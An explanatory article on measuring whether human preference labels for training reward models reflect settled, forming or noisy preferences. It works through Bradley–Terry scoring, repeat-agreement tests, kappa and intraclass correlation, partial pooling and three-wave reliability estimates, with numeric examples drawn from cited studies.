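# Estimating which human preferences are stable and which are still forming

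## What a preference label records and why a repeated answer can differ

Estimating the stability of preferences means using a person's choices to work out which of their preferences have settled and which are still changing. This has become a practical problem because developers train chatbots partly on human choices. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to take up running and gets a long answer with a week-by-week plan and a short one with a few tips. On Monday she marks the long one as better. On Thursday she sees the same two answers again, without her earlier mark, and picks the short one. Such reversals are common. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 judgments of this kind after three days and made the same choice in 68% of them. Whether a developer should keep Monday's mark, Thursday's, both or neither depends on why she switched.

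The woman is an annotator, a person whose choices or ratings help to train or test a model. She is asked which of two options she prefers. Most annotators are paid. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, used about 40 contractors. People can't judge every answer a chatbot might give, so developers build a reward model, which learns from human choices to score how much people would prefer an output. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this approach for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices, and another program learned to get high scores from the reward model.

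### From choices to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and makes the chance of choosing A over B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the long answer scores 1.2 and the short one 0.8, the gap is 0.4, and the model gives the long answer a 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, chance of being chosen. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of zero gives 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so a vote for the long answer raises the gap and a vote for the short answer lowers it. With one vote for each and no other data, the best-fitting gap is zero, so the model treats the woman who changed her mind as if she had no preference between the two answers.

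The 60% can be read in two ways. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe the standard reading in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: each annotator has a fixed bias and always makes the same choice, so the only chance is in which annotator the developer recruits. On that reading, an annotator's Monday and Thursday answers cannot differ. But Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula follows if the chance is in each comparison instead. Then every annotator picks the long answer 60% of the time and repeats her own choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The two readings produce identical data if each person answers only once.

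The second reading also explains how a stable preference can produce different answers. Someone with a gap of 1.39 has an 80% chance of choosing the long answer on any day, so the chance that two of their answers match is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The ten-person test produced the same figure, but real comparisons vary in strength, so the match proves nothing about those ten people. Still, about a third of repeated answers can differ even when no preference has changed.

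Carelessness can also change an annotator's answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model this in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* by multiplying the score gap by a number between 0 and 1 that represents the annotator's commitment. A commitment of 1 gives the ordinary formula, and a commitment of 0 makes both answers equally likely. A fully attentive annotator with a gap of 0.4 and a careless one (commitment 0.2) with a gap of 2 both choose the long answer 60% of the time, though the careless one has a much stronger preference.

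### The parts of an answer

Psychologists met the same difficulty in questionnaires on mood and personality. According to latent state–trait theory, as Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman (2016), in *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes*, explain it, one person's answers vary over time for three reasons: long-term change in the trait, short-term fluctuation with the situation, and random measurement error. Carried over to a comparison, this gives:

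gap at this moment = settled level + lasting change + temporary state + random error

If the total is positive, the person chooses A. The woman might have a settled level of +1.0 in favour of the long answer and no lasting change since Monday. On Thursday evening she is tired and reluctant to read, which takes off 0.8, and a random error of −0.5 brings the total to −0.3, so she picks the short answer. If the random error follows a logistic distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula applies again, with the sum of the other three parts in place of rA − rB. That sum is 0.2 here, which gives her a 55% chance of choosing the long answer that evening.

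*A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines the trait as the average for a person at a given time, so the theory allows the trait to change over a person's life. The theory does require repeated measurement, as Tinhof and Mayer (2025) stress in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, because a single answer is not enough to separate the trait from the occasion.

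A settled preference has an underlying level that stays the same, even if individual answers vary around it. A forming preference is still moving towards a level as the person gains experience or reflects. Drift is lasting change in the underlying preference, whether gradual or sudden. Noise is random variation in answers around a preference, while volatility is the rate at which the preference itself moves. Someone's answers can therefore flip back and forth around a level that never shifts, or be firm this year and just as firmly opposite next year because the preference itself has moved.

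One person can't answer enough questions for researchers to estimate all of this separately for every comparison, so they have to pool comparisons with similar topics or features into regions. One region might be all comparisons about how much detail a medical explanation should have. The same person may have settled preferences in that region and still be forming a preference about how warmly a chatbot should talk to her.

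Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that is not random measurement error. It includes variance from temporary states as well as stable traits, so high reliability does not mean that preferences are stable. If 5 units of variance come from stable traits, 3 from temporary states and 2 from error, reliability is 80%, but temporary states account for 3 of the 8 units that are not error.

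### Why the second answer differs

The simplest explanation is that the woman's preference did not change. She may have found the two answers nearly equal, or clicked the wrong button. Near-indifference matters less as the gap between the answers grows, but slips remain, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random response however large the gap. In training, the remedy for both kinds of error is to collect more labels and average them. A tie option also helps because it records indifference directly. Lambert's *Lecture 8* contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale used for early Claude models, which forced annotators to pick a side and so recorded indifference as a preference.

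Averaging can do harm that is easy to miss. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped labels before training two reward models. Swapping about 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for the other halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers. Yet with 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which few developers would notice.

A passing state shifts the gap in one direction for a while. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, let the Bradley–Terry scores depend on the annotator's state, so that training fits an average over states. Suppose the woman's gap is 1 when she is rested and −0.5 when she is tired. She then picks the long answer 73% of the time when rested and 38% when tired. If half her labels come from each condition, the average is 55% and the reward model learns a gap of 0.22, which matches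 neither condition. The effect of these states shrinks as labels accumulate, provided they vary independently and centre on the stable preference. But if a whole workforce does the same exhausting shifts, the bias can be in one direction and persist however much data is collected. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured the effect.

Some indirect evidence suggests that annotators' attention decays. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that agreement between annotators of Setswana political text fell from 92 to 60 over successive batches, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Confusion was at first concentrated in one pair of labels that was always hard to tell apart, but later spread to all pairs, and the paper describes "autopilot labelling". Because this evidence compares annotators with one another,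 it can't show that any one of them would have reversed an earlier answer. Where fatigue is the cause, it makes sense to shorten the sessions or discount the labels given by tired annotators.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question and responds only because an answer is required. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They distinguish this from a view that the person forms on the spot. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?", which a reader could take as balanced or as evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, but they would keep views formed on the spot, with caution, and improve how the question is asked. Someone who picks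 A in 75% of contexts does have a weak preference for A. Indifference also differs from a non-attitude, because a person who has weighed two answers and found them equal has given the developer useful information.

In another of Wu's experiments, fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then had to justify the choice, but on some trials the justification page showed them the answer they had rejected. They did not notice in 91% of 200 such swaps. This suggests that a label can have little preference behind it, but the evidence is limited because the page no longer showed the two answers side by side, and some of the justifications still fitted the answer the person had really chosen. The experiment most directly measures how poorly people keep track of a choice they have just made.

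A person's answer may also change because their preference is still forming. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people who revised their criteria while grading the outputs of language models. The paper calls this "criteria drift", although in the terms above it is closer to a forming preference. The woman may never have followed a training plan before Monday, and trying one for three days could teach her what she wants from such an answer. For this case, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) recommends presenting more comparisons and aligning the system with the preference that eventually forms.

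Finally, she may have had a firm preference that changed for good. A beginner wants every step spelled out, but a year and two races later she wants only the pace for Sunday. Her old labels were right when she gave them, and averaging them with the new ones produces a compromise she never wanted. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent choices more weight when a change is legitimate, and using noise-robust training when answers vary without a real change. If these remedies were swapped, extra weight on recent labels would make the model treat what she chose on one tired Thursday as her new preference, and noise-robust training could make it treat a real change of mind as error.

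### Steady answers to the wrong question

An annotator who gives the same answer every time may still tell the developer nothing useful. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an instruction to choose the more helpful answer. One annotator reads "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something she can act on. Each may apply her own reading consistently and do well on any repeat test, while the reward model combines three different qualities under one name. Detecting this requires interviews about how people understood the instruction, or statistical checks on whether an item works the same way across groups, because repeating the question cannot reveal it.

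A cruder habit, always clicking the left-hand answer, gives the same false impression of stability. An annotator who does this will agree with herself 100% of the time if the layout stays the same. Keswani and colleagues asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and shuffled the sides at every presentation, mainly to stop people recognising a repeated case. Shuffling also means that a left-clicker's choice changes whenever the patients swap sides.

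### What a single label leaves open

Most preference data contain one label per comparison. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), most comparisons went to a single annotator, and 10–20% of questions came from a shared pool used to check annotators against each other. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person rarely rates the same output twice. Agreement between different people can't show how consistently each person answers. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which could happen if they all had the same settled tastes but each chose the preferred side only about 84% of the time, or if each was perfectly consistent but their tastes differed.

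A single label is one bit of information that combines the effects of a settled level, a lasting change, a temporary state and an error, all scaled by an unknown degree of care. A different second label from the same person shows that something varied, but not what. The six histories in this table, whose gaps are invented, can all produce the same record, in which the person picks the long answer on Monday and the short answer on Thursday.

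| What happened | Gap on Monday | Gap on Thursday | Best guess for next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | +0.1 | +0.1 | Either answer |
| A slip on Thursday | +3.0 | +3.0 | Long |
| Tiredness on Thursday | +1.5 | −0.5 | Long, if rested |
| No view | None | None | Depends on layout and wording |
| A forming preference | +0.2 | −0.6 | Short, probably more firmly |
| A lasting change | +2.0 | −2.0 | Short |

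Even a long record of someone's choices can be ambiguous. Keswani and colleagues followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions and found that some relied on fewer and fewer features of the patients as time went on. This could be mental fatigue, which would make the early answers the ones to trust, or a preference taking shape, which would favor the later ones. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that they need to collect people's reasons as well.

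According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, ordinary training data typically include the prompt, the two answers, the label and often a timestamp. Time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing, and annotator identities are not reliably included. Without an identity, a researcher can't tell that Monday's label and Thursday's came from the same person.

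## Asking the same question twice

A developer who wants to know how far to trust a preference label can run a repeat test, in which the same person answers some of the same comparisons a second time. The person's repeat agreement is the share of those comparisons on which both answers match. This result depends on which comparisons the developer repeats, how soon, and how the page looks the second time.

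### Designing the test

Repeating a random sample of the items an annotator has judged gives a fair picture of their consistency across the whole dataset. Repeating only hard cases makes people look less consistent than they are. Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable on the kidney cases that participants considered harder. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, spread across the types of content, with at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 a rating, so a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. If the aim is to compare annotators, they should all repeat the same questions, so that nobody looks more consistent because they were given easier ones. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), which asked people which actions they wanted from a robot, measured everyone's consistency on the same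 20 scenarios.

The wait before repeating a question matters because people remember their earlier answers. Suppose the woman from the running example remembers a third of her earlier choices and repeats them. If she matches 68% of the rest, her measured agreement is 1/3 + 2/3 × 68%, or 79%. Ghafouri and colleagues put at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, which makes recall harder. But if both answers come from the same sitting, the same mood or tiredness affects both, and a temporary state looks like a stable preference. A wait of a week or two reduces both problems but also gives the preference time to change.

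Repeating the questions after both a short and a long delay can help separate lasting change from other inconsistency. If someone gives the same answer to 80% of the questions after half an hour and 70% after two weeks, lasting change probably explains at most the extra ten percentage points of disagreement. Fading memory of the first answers and a different mood may account for some of those points.

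The earlier answer should stay hidden when the question is repeated, because seeing it can change the result. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed participants the descriptions they had written about 22 months earlier of how an AI should behave, and 488 of 530 (92%) agreed that the text still represented their preferences. People may find it easy to endorse their own words, and a broad statement such as "be honest and polite" can stay true for someone whose choices between particular answers have changed. The 92% is therefore not comparable with the result of a blind repeat.

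The order of the answers needs the same care. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared positions for advertisements in chatbot answers, randomising the order of the two versions and estimating its effect. Leaving out ties, their method amounts to adding a constant, δ, to the Bradley–Terry gap in favour of whichever answer is labelled "Version A". If the true gap is zero and δ is 1, a person picks Version A 73% of the time. She then agrees with herself 61% of the time if the repeat keeps the same order, and 39% of the time if the answers swap places. A developer can therefore detect a position habit by swapping the answers in half of the repeats and comparing the agreement rates of the two halves.

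Including pairs of identical responses helps show whether people are paying attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two AI responses were. Each saw two pairs of identical responses, and also saw three other pairs twice, with the sides reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the identical pairs the top similarity rating in 46 of 48 judgments, so they were evidently reading. On the 24 repeats, they gave exactly the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning, and their ratings never moved by more than one point on the five-point scale. These conditions favour consistency, though, because each repeat came in the same round as the original and similarity is probably easier to judge than preference.

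### How strong a preference lies behind a match

The earlier sums for a 60% and an 80% chance of picking answer A follow a general rule. If the chance is p and the two choices are independent:

repeat agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

| Chance of picking A | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

A weak preference barely raises repeat agreement. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time would give the same answer twice 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin, and it would take about 2,500 repeats to tell the two apart with any confidence. An annotator with many weak but real preferences would therefore score near 50%, which is a problem for one of Ghafouri and colleagues' rules of thumb, that an annotator with such a score is probably producing non-attitudes.

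An agreement rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8 only if p is the same for every comparison. Someone with completely settled views on 36% of the comparisons who chose at random on the other 64% would also give the same answer twice 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). These two people need quite different treatment, but we can't tell them apart from the overall percentage.

A flip still suggests that the preference behind it is weak. Suppose half of a person's preferences are strong (p = 0.95) and half are weak (p = 0.6). She flips on 9.5% of the strong ones and 48% of the weak ones, so about 83% of her flips come from weak preferences, even though no preference has changed. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports results on moral questions that fit this pattern. Researchers asked the same people the same questions about kidney allocation in ten sessions over two weeks, varying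 only the order. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they answered slowly or found the decision difficult.

The formula also implies that a reward model can predict people's choices more accurately than people agree with each other or with themselves, because it doesn't have to reproduce the noise in a second human answer. Researchers often make the mistake of treating human agreement as a ceiling on accuracy. If a person picks A 80% of the time, a model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time, while the person matches her own earlier answer only 68% of the time. When repeat agreement is 68%, the best possible accuracy is between 68%, if she is certain about some comparisons and chooses at random on the rest, and 80%, if all the comparisons are alike. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for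 DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper calls a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels, but the same reasoning puts the best possible accuracy at predicting one expert's label between 71% and 83%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa takes this into account by comparing observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

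kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each answer occurs. If a person uses "A" and "B" equally often in both rounds, she would match herself 50% of the time by chance, so 68% agreement gives a kappa of (0.68 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.36. The experts' 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.41 to 0.43, depending on the version of the statistic.

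Kappa can mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. While checking the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of situations and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was zero. Something similar can happen with preferences. Suppose a woman picks the longer answer 80% of the time, whatever the question. If the developer codes her choices as "long" and "short", the agreement expected by chance is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. Her choices also agree 68% of the time when she is asked twice, so her kappa is zero even though she clearly prefers longer answers. If the developer codes the same choices by arbitrary labels, her kappa is 0.36. Kappa measures whether she reliably treats some comparisons differently from others, and a developer should report it together with raw agreement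 and the share of each answer.

On a rating scale, an exact match is too strict, because 70 and 71 out of 100 are practically the same answer. Weighted kappa deals with this by penalising large differences more than small ones. The other usual choice is the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation between items with the variation among repeated ratings of one item. For n ratings per item, *SCRIBE* (2026) gives the simplest version as:

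ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (n − 1) × MSW)

Here MSB is the mean square between items and MSW is the mean square within items, both from an analysis of variance. *SCRIBE* applies the formula to ratings from different people, but the formula works equally well for repeated ratings from one person.

Suppose a woman rates three answers twice, giving the first 85 and 75, the second 45 and 55, and the third 25 and 15. The mean square between answers (MSB) is 1,800 and the mean square within answers (MSW) is 50, so the intraclass correlation, which estimates the reliability of a single rating, is 1,750/1,850, or 0.95. If she averages her two ratings of each answer, reliability rises to 0.97. Now suppose the three answers are all mediocre, with average ratings of 55, 50 and 45, and her two ratings of each answer differ by as much as before. MSB falls to 50 and the intraclass correlation to zero.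 She is as consistent as she was, but the answers differ less from one another. Reliability figures from two datasets are therefore comparable only if the answers in them vary to a similar degree.

### What repeat tests have found

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then compared them again three days later without seeing their first choices. One answer in each pair was written with access to their personal memories and the other without. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). This happened in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called an answer "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". In the formula, these two rates correspond to p = 0.85 and p = 0.71.

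This is what one would expect if flips come mainly from weak preferences, but the sample is very small. Even if all 75 judgments were independent, the 95% range around 68% would run from about 57% to 79%, and the actual range is wider because the judgments come from only ten people. The 15-point difference between "much" and "slightly" has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be chance. A second answer of "about the same" also counts as a mismatch, so some of the apparent reversals may be milder than they sound. The researchers had selected the 15 pairs with the largest differences due to memory for each participant, so agreement on ordinary pairs may well be lower.

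In *DRACULA* (2026), users chose which actions an AI research assistant should take when writing reports. When they later chose again, their new selections predicted their old ones with an average F1 score of 0.672, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly predicted selections. GPT-5, working from each user's history, averaged 0.664. Individual users ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. GPT-5 predicted the less stable users' choices better than their own second answers did, but it did worse than the second answers of the most stable users. So there is still room for better models of people with steady preferences, which the averages alone don't show.

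A longer gap between ratings makes a changed answer harder to interpret. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator from a disability community rated some images again after six months. The weighted kappa was 0.54, usually described as moderate agreement, and most changes were to a neighbouring point on the scale. In several cases the rating went down, and the researchers identified a flaw the annotator might have missed the first time, such as a blindfold or a cane used in the wrong way. They conclude that the annotator's judgment had become more refined. That may be right, but the second round also had fewer images, so the annotator may have given each one more attention. Two rounds of ratings from one person aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

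### Accidental repeats in public datasets

Because planned repeats are rare, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental ones in two datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They paired prompts rated by the same annotator if the similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had seen the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the annotator's two scores differed by 15 points or more, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

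Neither figure measures how often people scored the same answer differently. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contained the same answer to the same prompt. In nearly all the others, the prompt was the same but the chatbot's answer differed, and a person who scores two different answers differently may be judging them well.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs PluriHarms itself treats one prompt as more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records its students' grades, while its partner asks more broadly for the students' personal details. Under the scoring rule that fits the paper's totals, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations came from people who agreed with PluriHarms about which prompt was worse and rated it clearly higher.

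The fairest evidence comes from the three pairs of prompts that a single researcher judged equivalent. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of the 281 observations, and by more than 30 in 17%. The most extreme annotator gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But even these prompts were not identical, and annotators as a group saw some difference between the two reactor requests, rating the first 80 on average and the second 65.

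For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were the same both times. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. They classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including an accurate answer about burying a geocache that one person scored at 89 and 15. They attributed 14 (32%) to preferences constructed on the spot and 4 (9%) to measurement artifacts, such as a score of 47 and then 1 for a chatbot that had repeated the user's question. They considered the last case (2%), in which an annotator gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing with a political statement, a genuine view that had not yet settled.

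The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, but they had selected these cases because the preference labels were inconsistent. They acknowledge that such a sample can't show how common non-attitudes are among all answers. Their classification also depends on their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, and took this as evidence that their categories were meaningful. But they had used the type of content to help assign the categories, so the pattern is partly a result of their method.

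They also consider the objection that people weren't paying attention. They reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and answer clear cases consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. This is a good argument against blaming a few bad annotators. It is less convincing for the greetings, because a bored but otherwise careful person could easily click anywhere on the scale after "Hello".

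Another objection is that a richer noise model, with separate settings for each annotator and item, could account for all of this. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but reply that the categories require different actions. A better noise estimate won't fix a confusing question or create a preference where none exists. They also think inconsistency pushes ratings in one direction, which simple noise models handle badly.

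That last claim depends on a different measure, which they also used for their most striking result, that leaving out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This measure divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of the same person's ratings. It doesn't use repeated answers. A careful annotator who considers some privacy prompts harmless and others serious could therefore get a high "inconsistency" ratio.

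The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated five-person votes, drawing voters only from this half changed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the other half changed it on 11. The verdicts depend on who votes, but the simulation can't show which half is right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators this way would improve a reward model.

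### A reproducible average

A dataset can look highly reliable even if the people in it answer inconsistently. Ai and colleagues repeatedly divided their conversations into random halves, estimated in each half how much people liked each of four advertisement positions, and compared the results. The split-half reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a "sponsored" label and 0.966 when they did not. They state that these figures are not a ceiling on human performance.

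A group's average preference can be very stable even when its members often change their answers. If 1,000 people each pick the long answer with 60% probability each time, and they are split into two groups of 500, each group will choose it about 60% of the time, give or take two points. Yet a person asked twice will give the same answer only 52% of the time. The average may be enough for a developer who wants one chatbot for everybody, but it is nearly useless for a personal assistant, which serves only one person.

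### Estimating stability from a few repeats

Estimating how stable one person's preferences are takes more repeated questions than most developers will collect. With 20 repeats and a true agreement rate of 80%, the standard error is still about nine percentage points. With three repeats, the raw agreement rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, which is too coarse to justify labeling a person's preferences unstable.

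Partial pooling makes better use of such data by combining a person's own results with what is typical of other people. The typical value counts as a certain number of imaginary repeats:

estimate = (typical agreement × its weight + matches) / (its weight + repeats)

Suppose people agree with themselves 80% of the time on average, and we count that average as 10 observations. If a woman's answers match in none of three repeats, her estimated agreement rate is (0.8 × 10 + 0)/(10 + 3) = 8/13, or about 0.62. If all three matched, the estimate would be 11/13, or about 0.85. With 8 matches in 20 repeats, it would be 16/30, or about 0.53, and her own answers would count twice as much as the average.

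The weight given to the average should depend on how much people's true agreement rates differ. In the usual statistical model for this calculation, a beta distribution, a mean of 0.8 that counts as 10 observations implies that these rates have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If the standard deviation is about 7 points, the average counts as 30 observations and the estimate for the woman with no matches is 0.73. A developer can estimate the spread from all annotators' repeats together, after allowing for variation due to chance.

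The same method works for regions. If people match only 65% of their repeats on how warmly a chatbot should talk, the woman's estimate for that region should start from 65%, and three mismatches bring it down to 6.5/13, or 50%. If she is unusually steady on everything else, the starting point should be higher. A hierarchical model handles both adjustments together:

log-odds of a match = overall level + person + region + person in that region

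The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a match and the chance of a mismatch. The model pulls each adjustment towards zero when there is little evidence for it. An annotator who rates 2,000 items with a 5% repeat rate supplies 100 repeats, or 20 for each of five regions, so her own answers outweigh the average across annotators, which counts as much as 10 repeats. An annotator who rates 200 items supplies only two repeats per region, so her estimates will mostly reflect how consistent other people are.

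## Separating measurement error from lasting change with three or more waves

Asking people the same question twice shows how often their answers change, but not how many of the changes last. Suppose 1,000 people rate how much detail they like in a chatbot's answers, then rate it again a year later, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.6. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean that the first ratings didn't help predict the second. A result of 0.6 could mean that the rating scale is noisy and nobody's preference moved, or that the scale is perfect and many people changed their minds. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) explains that, for personality tests, one retest correlation can't separate error from real change, but more than two measurements can. Researchers therefore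 need at least three rounds of measurement, called waves, and some assumptions about how preferences change.

### What the third wave adds

The sociologist David Heise worked out the calculation in 1969. Each answer reflects an underlying preference plus random error. Let R be the reliability of the answers, and let s12 be the stability from wave 1 to wave 2, meaning the correlation between people's underlying preferences at those two times. If reliability is the same at every wave, error shrinks each observed correlation by the factor R:

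r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

With two waves there is only the first equation, and it has two unknowns. A correlation of 0.6 could be 0.6 × 1 (a noisy scale and no change), 1 × 0.6 (a perfect scale and a lot of change) or 0.75 × 0.8. A third wave helps if we assume that where people move after wave 2 depends only on where they were at wave 2, and not on where they were at wave 1. The stability over the whole period is then s12 × s23, which gives a third equation:

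r13 = R × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities:

R = r12 × r23 / r13

Dividing r13 by this R gives the stability from wave 1 to wave 3:

s13 = r13² / (r12 × r23)

This works because random error lowers a correlation by the same amount however far apart the waves are, while lasting change accumulates. Suppose all three correlations are 0.6. Reliability is then 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, and stability is 0.36/0.36 = 1. Ratings from waves 1 and 3 agree as well as those from neighbouring waves, so all the inconsistency must be error. If the correlation between waves 1 and 3 is 0.5 instead, reliability rises to 0.36/0.5 = 0.72 and stability falls to 0.25/0.36 = 0.69, which means that people answer with less error but their preferences change between those waves.

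A stability of 0.69 describes how well people kept their relative positions, not that 69% of them kept their preference. If all 1,000 people came to want one point more detail, stability would still be 1. Heise's R is stricter than reliability as defined earlier, which counts temporary states as signal. A bad mood that passes before the next wave lowers the correlation just as a slip in answering does, so Heise's calculation treats both as error.

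### Where the calculation fails

In *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, Hout and Hastings (2012) applied the method to 265 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Interviewers questioned the same people in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts such as age and education, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. But five questions had estimates near 1.1, and a share of variance cannot exceed 1. Hout and Hastings suspect that these questions are very reliable and that chance variation in the correlations pushed the estimates above 1.

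For one question, about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government, the estimated reliability was 10. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the second and third waves, so people were rating a different administration, and their earlier answers hardly predicted their third-wave answers. The estimate is calculated by dividing by r13, so it can take almost any value when r13 is close to zero. For example, if r12 is 0.5, r23 is 0.1 and r13 is 0.005, the estimated reliability is 10.

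Unequal reliability is a milder problem. If people answer more carefully at some waves than at others, the formula still gives the reliability of the middle wave, though the stability estimate may be wrong. Repeated errors are worse. If people misread the question the same way every time, or remember and repeat their old answers, all three correlations rise and the formula counts the errors as part of people's preferences.

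The reliability estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that wave 1 has no further influence after wave 2. Hout and Hastings doubt that this holds for employment during the late-2000s recession, because people who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 were probably more likely to be working again in 2010 than people who had no job in either year. The assumption can also fail for preferences if people tend to return to an old favourite. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations can bias the reliability estimate badly, and that the estimate can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when stability is low.

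Suppose the true reliability is 0.8. Half of the reliable variance comes from preferences that never change, and the other half from influences that correlate at only 0.5 from one wave to the next. Neighbouring waves then correlate at 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.6, and waves 1 and 3 at 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 0.5. These are the same correlations as before, so Heise's formula again gives a reliability of 0.72, which is now too low. Three waves provide only enough information to calculate the estimate, so they can't also be used to check it.

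### Whether a new answer sticks

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, object that Heise's method assumes each change carries forward into the next wave, which is what they want to test. They compare a "settled dispositions" account, in which each answer is a person's fixed level plus a deviation that doesn't affect later answers, with an "active updating" account, in which each answer starts from the previous one, so changes last. If a woman rates detailed answers 2 out of 7 at wave 1 and 6 at wave 2, the settled dispositions account predicts a wave 3 rating of 4, the average of the first two, while the active updating account predicts 6.

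Their test estimates how much weight the nearer answer deserves:

expected answer 3 = α + β × [φ × answer 2 + (1 − φ) × answer 1]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. A φ of 0.5 means that both earlier answers are equally useful, as the settled account predicts. As φ rises towards 1, the second answer matters more than the first, which suggests that some changes lasted. If all three correlations are 0.6 and answers vary equally at each wave, φ is 0.5. If the correlation between waves 1 and 3 is 0.5 instead, and the other two stay at 0.6, φ is 0.68. Even if preferences follow a pure updating process, φ stays well below 1, because the second answer contains random error and the first therefore still helps predict the third. So φ shows whether lasting change is present, but it is a poor measure of how much there is.

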